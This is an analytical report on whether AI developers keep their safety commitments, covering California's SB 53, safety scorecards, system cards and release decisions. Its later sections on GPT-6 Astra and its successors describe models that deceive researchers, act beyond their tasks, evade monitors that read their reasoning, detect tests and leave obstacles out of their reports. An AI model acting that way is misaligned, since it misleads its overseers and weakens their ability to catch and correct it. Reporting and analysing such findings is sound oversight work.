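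In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI Report Card* lists shutdown controls and independent audits among OpenAI's requests. An audit requirement would fill the largest gap in the law, since the state has no regular way to learn whether a company followed its framework.

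### Whether enforceable promises make companies promise less

If breaking a promise costs money, a sensible lawyer will advise the company to promise less. OpenAI's two frameworks look like an example. The company says that its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law, but it has designated the more modest Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as meeting "the baseline legal requirements", as its framework under SB 53. In the designated framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not commit it to consulting any.

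This is fairly good evidence that legal duties affect how companies write, but it doesn't show that the law made the frameworks vague, because they already were. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study appeared in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, though companies had known since September that the law was coming. According to the study, low scores may also be natural in such a young field. Still, the frameworks scored this low before SB 53's penalties applied, so those penalties aren't needed to explain cautious wording.

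SB 53 also limits how much a company can gain by moving its promises out of the framework it named under the act. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If OpenAI falsely announced that a model had passed every test in the Preparedness Framework, it could be liable even though that framework isn't the one it named under the act. The ban would not apply if OpenAI broke its promise to run the tests and openly admitted it.

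Legislators could stop the retreat by specifying what a framework must contain, but they would risk locking in methods that the science soon overtakes, as Anthropic's three-monthly tests showed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that companies should design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and that government bodies should check what companies claim about it. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. It recommends that California settle some choices early, including how detailed a framework should be.

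This is a reasonable answer to the objection if the checking is real. A vague promise would then be a temporary problem, because regulators would learn from incidents and reports which promises to make specific. At the moment the trust is much further along than the verification. The act orders no audits, the most serious incident of the year may have fallen outside its reporting duty, and OpenAI answered a subpoena partly with blog posts. Ziosi and the co-authors accept much of this, and write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. (The small world of AI policy shows in the list of contributors. One has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.)

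### Whether binding rules favour the incumbents

The other worry is that large developers want rules because small ones can't afford them. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. Safeguards can be expensive. Fortune quoted OpenAI as saying its tighter security after the intrusion had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

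Those costs came from securing OpenAI's own experiments, not from complying with SB 53. The act requires much less of small companies. A developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to write a framework or summarise its risk assessments. It still has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect whistleblower protections. A developer that has not trained a model above the computing threshold has no duties under the act.

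Required audits would cost more, but probably not enough to keep out a company large enough for the act to cover. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost 0.06% to 0.12% of revenue. A high-assurance audit, at several million dollars a year, would cost closer to 1%, which a fast-growing company might resent but could usually pay. The shortage of qualified auditors could be a bigger obstacle. The largest developers may hire most of them, and a smaller rival could miss its release date while waiting for an audit.

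OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 doesn't reveal much about its motives. The company opposed the original bill, which suggests it didn't see the act as protection from competitors. Its later request for a tougher version could reflect a lesson from the intrusion, a wish to repair its reputation or a calculation that rivals would now find the new requirements harder to meet, and any of these would have produced the same letter. A better way to judge whether a proposed duty protects large companies from competitors is to check whether it gets heavier as a company grows, as the duties in SB 53 do.

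Exempting small developers also has a drawback. The legislature noted in the act that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology, which has published the current definitions of who is covered, must recommend whether to update them. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a definition applies to a given company. This is often difficult at present, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, and private companies need not publish their revenue. Someone who suspects a lesser-known developer of breaking SB 53 may therefore first have to find out whether the act applies to it.

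## What can be learned from the public record alone

Most people who want to know whether an AI developer keeps its promises have to rely on system cards, safety frameworks, blog posts and news reports, because they can't audit the company or subpoena its records. Several groups of researchers have turned this material into scores and grades. These are a fairly good guide to what companies publish, but a much poorer guide to what they do.

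### Scoring the 2023 pledge

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to score companies on the White House's 2023 commitments. They covered sixteen signatories: the fifteen from 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the pledge, and scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator.

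The researchers scored an indicator 1 if they found documents in which the company showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 if they found no such documents or none with enough detail. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every indicator, and the whole group settled disagreements.

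OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53% (the abstract gives 52%).

Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper reports an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, but the detailed results give 23%, and the table of scores shows only ten zeros. The figures differ because the researchers decided that Palantir doesn't develop frontier models, so in the detailed results they gave it all three points for securing weights by default. Without Palantir, the average is 18%.

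Default points also explain the highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, because a company whose models produce neither gets full marks. Palantir got four more points this way, so default points made up half of its total of 14.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The scores don't show the reason for the gap. The members may well behave better, but they also include some of the largest companies on the list, which can afford more people to write documentation, and the forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help members comply with such pledges.

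### What a point means, and what a zero means

One indicator comes from the promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", which means watching for employees who might steal a model. To earn the point, a company must run such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that a programme exists. Meta scored zero because it had announced plans for a programme but gave no evidence of having set one up. Nvidia and Salesforce sell insider-threat detection to their customers, but they scored zero because neither said clearly that it protected its own AI systems this way. OpenAI also scored zero, although the source listed beside its entry is an article called *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees*.

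Nvidia probably took some steps to stop its staff stealing its models. The zero means only that Nvidia hadn't described them.

Suppose companies A and B protect their weights in the same way. Each stores the files in an isolated environment, lets only 40 engineers open them, and monitors those engineers for signs of theft. Company A explains this in a blog post. Company B publishes nothing because its head of security thinks an explanation would help thieves. A gets three points out of three and B gets none, which puts them ten percentage points apart on the overall score. Company C then copies A's blog post without taking any of the precautions, and also gets three points. The scoring therefore ranks C equal to A and above B, even though C's weights are the least protected against theft.

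Both errors have real examples. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it didn't say whether the exercises covered the risks named in the pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations. Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

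A zero is weaker evidence that a company lacks a safeguard if the company had a good reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of companies with an insider-threat programme describe it publicly, and 10% of companies without one claim to have it. A reader who initially thinks a company is 50% likely to have a programme should raise that estimate to 80% after seeing a 1, but lower it only to 40% after seeing a zero. By contrast, a company that offers rewards for reporting flaws wants outsiders to know about them. If 95% of companies with such a scheme advertise it, and 2% of those without one pretend to, a zero should lower the same reader's estimate from 50% to about 5%. Most of the eight companies that scored zero on this commitment probably had no scheme that clearly covered their AI, but the ten that scored zero on weight security may still have had substantial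 security measures.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is broader in scope. It grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop and release AI, whether or not they promised to do what it measures. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, the July public radio item that WBUR first published, is based on this outside review.

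The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used investigative journalism. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai completed.

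Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew. They were the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

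| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks | Published framework? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | no |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | no |
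| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | no |

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers complained that few thresholds were numerical. They criticized OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its safety advisers, Meta for giving its board no stated power over releases, and xAI for not naming a decision-maker.

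Anyone can confirm these criticisms of the rules by reading the frameworks, but the criticisms don't show whether a company complies, since it can follow a weak framework perfectly.

The table does contain two apparent breaches. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) both signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 and so promised to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the institute could find no framework from either.

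OpenAI itself disclosed one of the more useful facts in the Index, that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Future of Life Institute notes that no other company explained how its outside tests related to internal deployment. OpenAI was also the only company that the institute advised to assess risks earlier. Companies might therefore conclude that it is safer to disclose less in the next survey.

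### What system cards leave out

Both scorecards mostly record whether a company reported its tests, and give little information on whether the report was good enough to check. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a standard for such reports, STREAM, after consulting 23 experts. It lists what a system card should include about tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then applied it to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the researchers judged the reporting separately before all three agreed on a result. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment.

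Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met, in full or in part, by at least one card, so most of the standard was achievable. But no card came close to meeting 16 for any single test. Anthropic met 11 of 23 criteria on its best-reported test, and Google met 5 of 19 on its best. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long biological questions.

The gaps could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI's system card accurately reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, but a reader would have wrongly concluded that there had been no progress. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models the harder version it recommends, in which they must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated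 which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so nobody had broken a promise.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison flatters the model.)

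None of the three cards met the remaining seven criteria. All lacked an example question, although all three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* advises developers to publish one with any dangerous details removed. All lacked a full account of how the testers got the model to perform at its best. None stated what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest by giving a threshold for each test, but it didn't explain how it combined the results into a verdict.

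The last omission matters most for checking a promise to hold back a dangerous model. Suppose a company reports scores of 60%, 45% and 80% on three biology tests and concludes that the model is below its threshold. If the company never said which scores would have put the model above the threshold, an outsider can't tell whether it applied its rule or chose the answer it wanted.

Three cards from 2025 can't show how companies report now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and they recommended repeating the exercise on later models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a broader framework for reporting tests of any kind, with a tool for continuously monitoring what developers publish. Such a tool would help because a comparison done by hand is out of date within a few releases.

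Developers disclose much less about AI agents, the products that browse, book and buy on a user's behalf. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of 30 leading agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own. A company can publish a careful system card for a model but almost nothing about the product that people use.

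### Objections to scorecards

A scorecard's result depends on what its makers count. Wang and colleagues gave every indicator equal weight, so a company got as much credit for publishing a list of prohibited uses as for testing its model against every danger named in the pledge. Their data allow a partial check of how much this matters. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, the average falls from 53% to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google, but the same six companies remain the top six.

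A company's total score is more reliable than any one of the points that make it up. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 individual judgements, or 76%. About half of the final scores are 1s, so two people guessing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time.

Some of the Index's indicators are harder to defend, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company could keep all its promises and still fail both. If the indicators in each area counted equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall grade, too little to explain an F.

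The graders' independence is also a fair concern. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent members of its panel share its worries. The institute says it chose people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. But a grader with no financial stake can still mark harshly, and small differences in harshness matter near a grade boundary. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 (one sentence in the Index still gives it a C+). Slightly more lenient grading could therefore have changed the headline that nobody scored above a C+, but it would not have closed the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33.

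Only four companies appear in both studies. Wang and colleagues ranked them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and the Index has the same order except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. This similarity suggests that the panel's views didn't distort the ranking much. It is weaker evidence that the companies deserve their places, because both studies relied heavily on what the companies had written about themselves, and a false statement could have skewed both rankings.

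Mistral objected that the Index penalises open models. It told Axios that businesses using its models can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that "open, independently scrutinized models" are a check on the power of a few companies. The objection has some merit, because anyone can download an open model and test it, and may learn things that no system card would include. But these tests don't show whether Mistral tested the model before release, and openness doesn't replace the framework that Mistral promised in Seoul.

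The main worry about scorecards is that they reward paperwork. The Index partly addresses this by counting companies' conduct where possible. For example, Meta's written policy on whistleblowers was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They could do so only because those disputes had become public. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. If so, those discussions could improve safety or only the companies' answers to the survey.

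The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. But those reports can leave out a lot. OpenAI disclosed only about a third of its losses of control over its agents, and a grader would have had no way to know this until California's attorney general investigated.

### Which promises the public record can settle

Public evidence is most useful for checking promises to disclose information. Only seven of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators cover such promises, all from the commitment to report publicly on each model's abilities, limits, proper and improper uses, safety tests, social risks and results of adversarial testing. A company could have met the other 23 without saying so publicly.

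The ranking changes considerably when only those seven points are counted. Anthropic earned all seven. Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia earned six. OpenAI, first overall, earned five, as did Cohere, Meta and Microsoft, and Apple earned one. OpenAI lost two points because the o1 system card gave no comprehensive account of the model's limitations and because its usage policies listed forbidden uses but not appropriate ones. Together the sixteen companies earned 72 of the 112 available points, so they missed more than a third of the points for the promises that are easiest to check. Some could reply that their flagship model was outside the pledge's scope, or that the researchers set too high a standard for "comprehensive".

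The public record is reliable on promises about procedure mainly when someone other than the company confirms the step. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because each had signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. The government announced those agreements, so readers don't have to take the companies' word that they exist, but readers still can't see what the companies shared.

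Outsiders usually can't verify promises about decisions from the public record, because system cards rarely give enough detail to connect the test results with the rule. But when a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, outsiders can at least look for the visible safeguards that the rule required.

The public record shows almost nothing about how much influence trust and safety teams have over releases. Wang and colleagues gave only two of the sixteen companies, Google and Inflection, the point for empowering these teams. They awarded it for building safety assessments into the steps before a launch and for authorising teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. This is decent evidence that the teams had a role, but it can't show whether either company ever changed a release because its team objected.

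## Whether commitments have changed release decisions

Developers have delayed, restricted or withheld models several times since 2019, usually citing safety. They have also released models when their own testers were uneasy, or without a report that outsiders expected. Both kinds of decision are easy to over-interpret, because a company can hold a model back for reasons unrelated to any commitment and can release a bad model without breaking one.

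### When a delay counts as evidence

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, whose weights anyone would be able to download. At the first delay, in June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "unexpected and quite amazing" but gave no details, according to AiNews. In July the company said it needed more time for safety checks. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Aidan Clark, who led the project, as wanting a model "we’re proud of along every axis". Those axes include programming skill as well as safety, and the Chinese developer Moonshot had released a strong open model that same week. OpenAI published its model in August. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns and how much to competition.

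Besides principle, a delay can come from cost, an unfinished product or a wish for publicity. A company may lack the chips to serve a large model to millions of users, or want another month to fix its faults. It may also gain from letting people know that it has built something too powerful to sell. A delay is therefore good evidence that commitments matter only if it meets three conditions:

1. The company had published the rule beforehand. Otherwise it could have chosen a reason after deciding to wait.
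2. A test result triggered the rule. Otherwise the rule and the delay may have nothing to do with each other.
3. Following the rule cost the company something, such as sales, computing power or customers' patience. A company that doesn't take its promises seriously will still make gestures that are free.

A case that meets all three conditions still doesn't prove that a commitment changed the decision, since cautious executives might have done the same without a rule. A bad release counts against a company's commitments only if a rule applied to it and the company released it without doing what the rule required.

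### Restraint without a rule

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the oldest well-known case. In February, the company announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It worried that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates from Brown University had already built a copy.

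OpenAI's 2018 charter had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but it set no threshold for doing so, and no test result triggered the decision to delay release. The company had no product to sell at the time, so it gave up little by waiting, and the announcement brought it a lot of press coverage. The staff may well have been sincerely worried, but no promise required them to wait.

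In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November. After that, it couldn't add filters to other people's copies or cut off users who misused them, so leaving material out of training was one of the few precautions that could remain effective after release.

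Customers who test their own security would presumably have preferred the stronger model, so Moonshot's step meets the condition about cost. But Moonshot didn't sign the Seoul pledge, and it doesn't appear to have published a threshold that required the removal. The case is decent evidence that a developer will make a model somewhat less capable to prevent misuse, but it doesn't show whether commitments work.

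### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 comes much closer to meeting the test. Since 2023, the company's policy had required stronger protections for any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Its testers could not rule out that Opus 4 could do this. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with the stronger protections, known as ASL-3, and called them precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold.

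The best evidence that the rule mattered is that Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the ASL-3 protections, because it judged that the model didn't need them. If the company had added the protections for publicity, or because it wanted them on everything, it would probably have applied them to both models.

The protections also have drawbacks. In research Anthropic published in early 2025, a version of its classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

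However, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of the standard eight days earlier, so it kept an easier promise than the one it first made. There is also no sign that Anthropic delayed the release for the protections, which it had been preparing for months. The commitment probably changed the terms on which Anthropic offered the model, but not whether or when it did so.

### Releases that went ahead anyway

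The clearest breach of a release procedure happened in India in late 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's technology. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the board had reviewed them only afterwards.

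The release in this case broke an internal rule that the companies don't seem to have made public at the time, so nobody outside them could have noticed the breach. The public learned of it about a year and a half later, and only because a former employee talked to a newspaper and Microsoft, which had first denied the breach, checked and admitted it.

OpenAI's update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 did more visible harm but broke no rule. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the automated tests and user trials looked good, and it later called this the wrong decision. Its Preparedness Framework covers catastrophic dangers, not flattery,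 and no published rule required the company to act on testers' impressions.

The episode led OpenAI to promise that it would treat deception, unreliability and similar behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them exactly and its other metrics looked good. This promise became important in September 2026.

Late or missing system cards are harder to classify. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no card and told TechCrunch that none was coming, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI also said the model beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Whether OpenAI broke the 2023 White House pledge depends on how one reads it. The version OpenAI signed covers only models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier".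 GPT-4.1 was probably exempt if "current" means the day of each release, but probably covered if it means July 2023, when OpenAI signed.

Google had less of an excuse with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released an experimental version to the public in March 2025, presented it as its most intelligent model, and published a model card about three weeks later. People used the model in the meantime without knowing how it had done on safety tests, but Google could say it had kept its pledge because the pledge sets no deadline for a report.

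OpenAI has been more punctual with its recent flagships, publishing the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the models' release days. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) initially contained incorrect scores on a health test, which the company had run with the wrong settings. According to the card's change log, OpenAI corrected the scores on 22 September, almost three weeks after the launch.

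### GPT-6 Astra, released at the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra is a disputed case because OpenAI slowed the model's release under its framework, then released it at the framework's highest danger level. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It told Axios that it had expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a follow-up by Axios, described this as perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking skills.

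OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra gradually, starting on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got the model first, paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, and OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The delay itself meets the three conditions fairly well. The rule had been public since April 2025, and OpenAI announced the result that triggered it within a day. How much OpenAI gave up by waiting is less certain because it hadn't announced a release date, but the wait can't have been longer than the 27 days between the announcement of the result and the launch. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's work with outside tools for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost" (*Safety overview*, 2026).

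Publicity could explain some of this. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI needed to look careful. At the launch, Altman used the delay as a selling point. In Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, he attributes the time it took to a new standard of safety and predicts that the model will be "worth the wait". A company can profit from a delay that it also had a duty to make, so the publicity motive only weakens the evidence.

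The framework did not forbid the release, because it allows OpenAI to offer a Critical model with adequate safeguards. Critics who think no such model should be sold are objecting to the rule, not to a breach of it. However, the framework required OpenAI to have safeguards during development, and to halt development until it had written its Critical standard.

OpenAI reports that it met the requirement for safeguards during development. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints (copies saved during training), isolated the model more strictly, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. It also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use and limited that use at first.

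The requirement to halt is much harder to check. OpenAI wrote that it paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards until it could bring that work into compliance. Whether this partial pause was enough depends on when the company finished writing its Critical standard. If it had done so by 6 August, when it reached its conclusion about Astra, it had no duty to halt. If it needed another two weeks, any training of Astra in those two weeks may have broken the rule. OpenAI could reply that the duty began only on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical rather than possibly Critical. In its account of internal deployment, the company gives the order of these events but not their dates, so an outsider can't tell whether the pause was enough.

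People also disagree about whether the safeguards at launch were adequate. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring Astra's written reasoning, even though the model could evade the monitors in adversarial tests and was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote. But when the company replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

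*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, disputes how much such results prove. It argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counted as better alignment could be a warning sign, presumably because a model that conceals its misbehaviour well also gets fewer flags. The framework can't resolve this disagreement, because it leaves OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. (The complaint about missing risk tiers concerns OpenAI's other framework.)

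The framework probably affected when and how OpenAI released Astra, but it probably could not have prevented the release. By 10 August, when the extra testing had barely begun, OpenAI had already said that it would eventually release the model.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after that launch, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as reported by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and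 expected it to be a major improvement, especially on work without human help.

OpenAI had a public rule, at least in outline. It had promised in 2025 that deception could block a launch, and its September system card described alignment tests that could block a model's internal use. The Preparedness Framework may also have played a part, because it requires protection against both misuse of a model with Critical hacking ability and misbehaviour by the model itself. But OpenAI had not published the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, and its rule didn't specify how much deception would block a launch.

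In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, scientists mostly welcomed the decision but complained that they couldn't examine it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had made the decision, and said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he noted that the information released so far didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

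OpenAI had unusually good reasons to look careful that week. Its president was due to sign the Joint Commitment at the White House the next day. California's attorney general was investigating the company and served a subpoena the day after that. According to Forlini, Altman had called two weeks earlier for government help in arranging an international slowdown treaty. But publicity alone seems an unlikely explanation, because a company under investigation for losing control of its agents would hardly choose to advertise that its newest model had tried to deceive the company's researchers.

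The cost is easier to estimate now that the successor is out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 7 October | OpenAI publishes a safety update on two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 26 October | OpenAI publishes safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra, and gives the testing organisation SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra |
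| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies SecureBio with updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with a system card |

OpenAI withheld only one model in the 6.1 series. It published a card for GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later, as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol was also on sale before its successor arrived, as the price comparison in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) shows. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the withheld model, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The critical review that disputed the evidence on Astra's alignment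 also claimed that GPT-6.1 could largely be trained within a week. If so, OpenAI didn't lose much computing power either. Withholding the model therefore did set OpenAI back, but only modestly, and much less than the headlines about a cancelled model suggested.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

OpenAI did not present GPT-6.2 Astra as a clear improvement in alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

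The finding about omitted obstacles suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the accuracy of a model's reports to its users was one of the public concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may require only that a new model be roughly as good as the one already on sale, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse than that. The same standard would then block GPT-6.1 Astra and allow GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI could also have held back one model when public attention was at its height and been less strict seven weeks later. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need both models' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and the main findings compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra instead.

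Even those scores might be misleading. Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the cause. This worry is more serious when the model is better at recognising tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally at its High level for AI self-improvement, so a different rule in the framework also required safeguards before release. OpenAI said these were its strongest so far. Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting that the model had reached the level "rather than dodging", but doubted that the precautions would be enough if it mattered most. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter protections against hacking might hinder customers' legitimate research on security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

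One change before the launch is unusually well documented because the outside tester described it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model with different safeguards. One early version, which had no separate filters for biological content, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same tests. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Every version with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users might never have noticed that the system was relying on only one of its two layers of protection.

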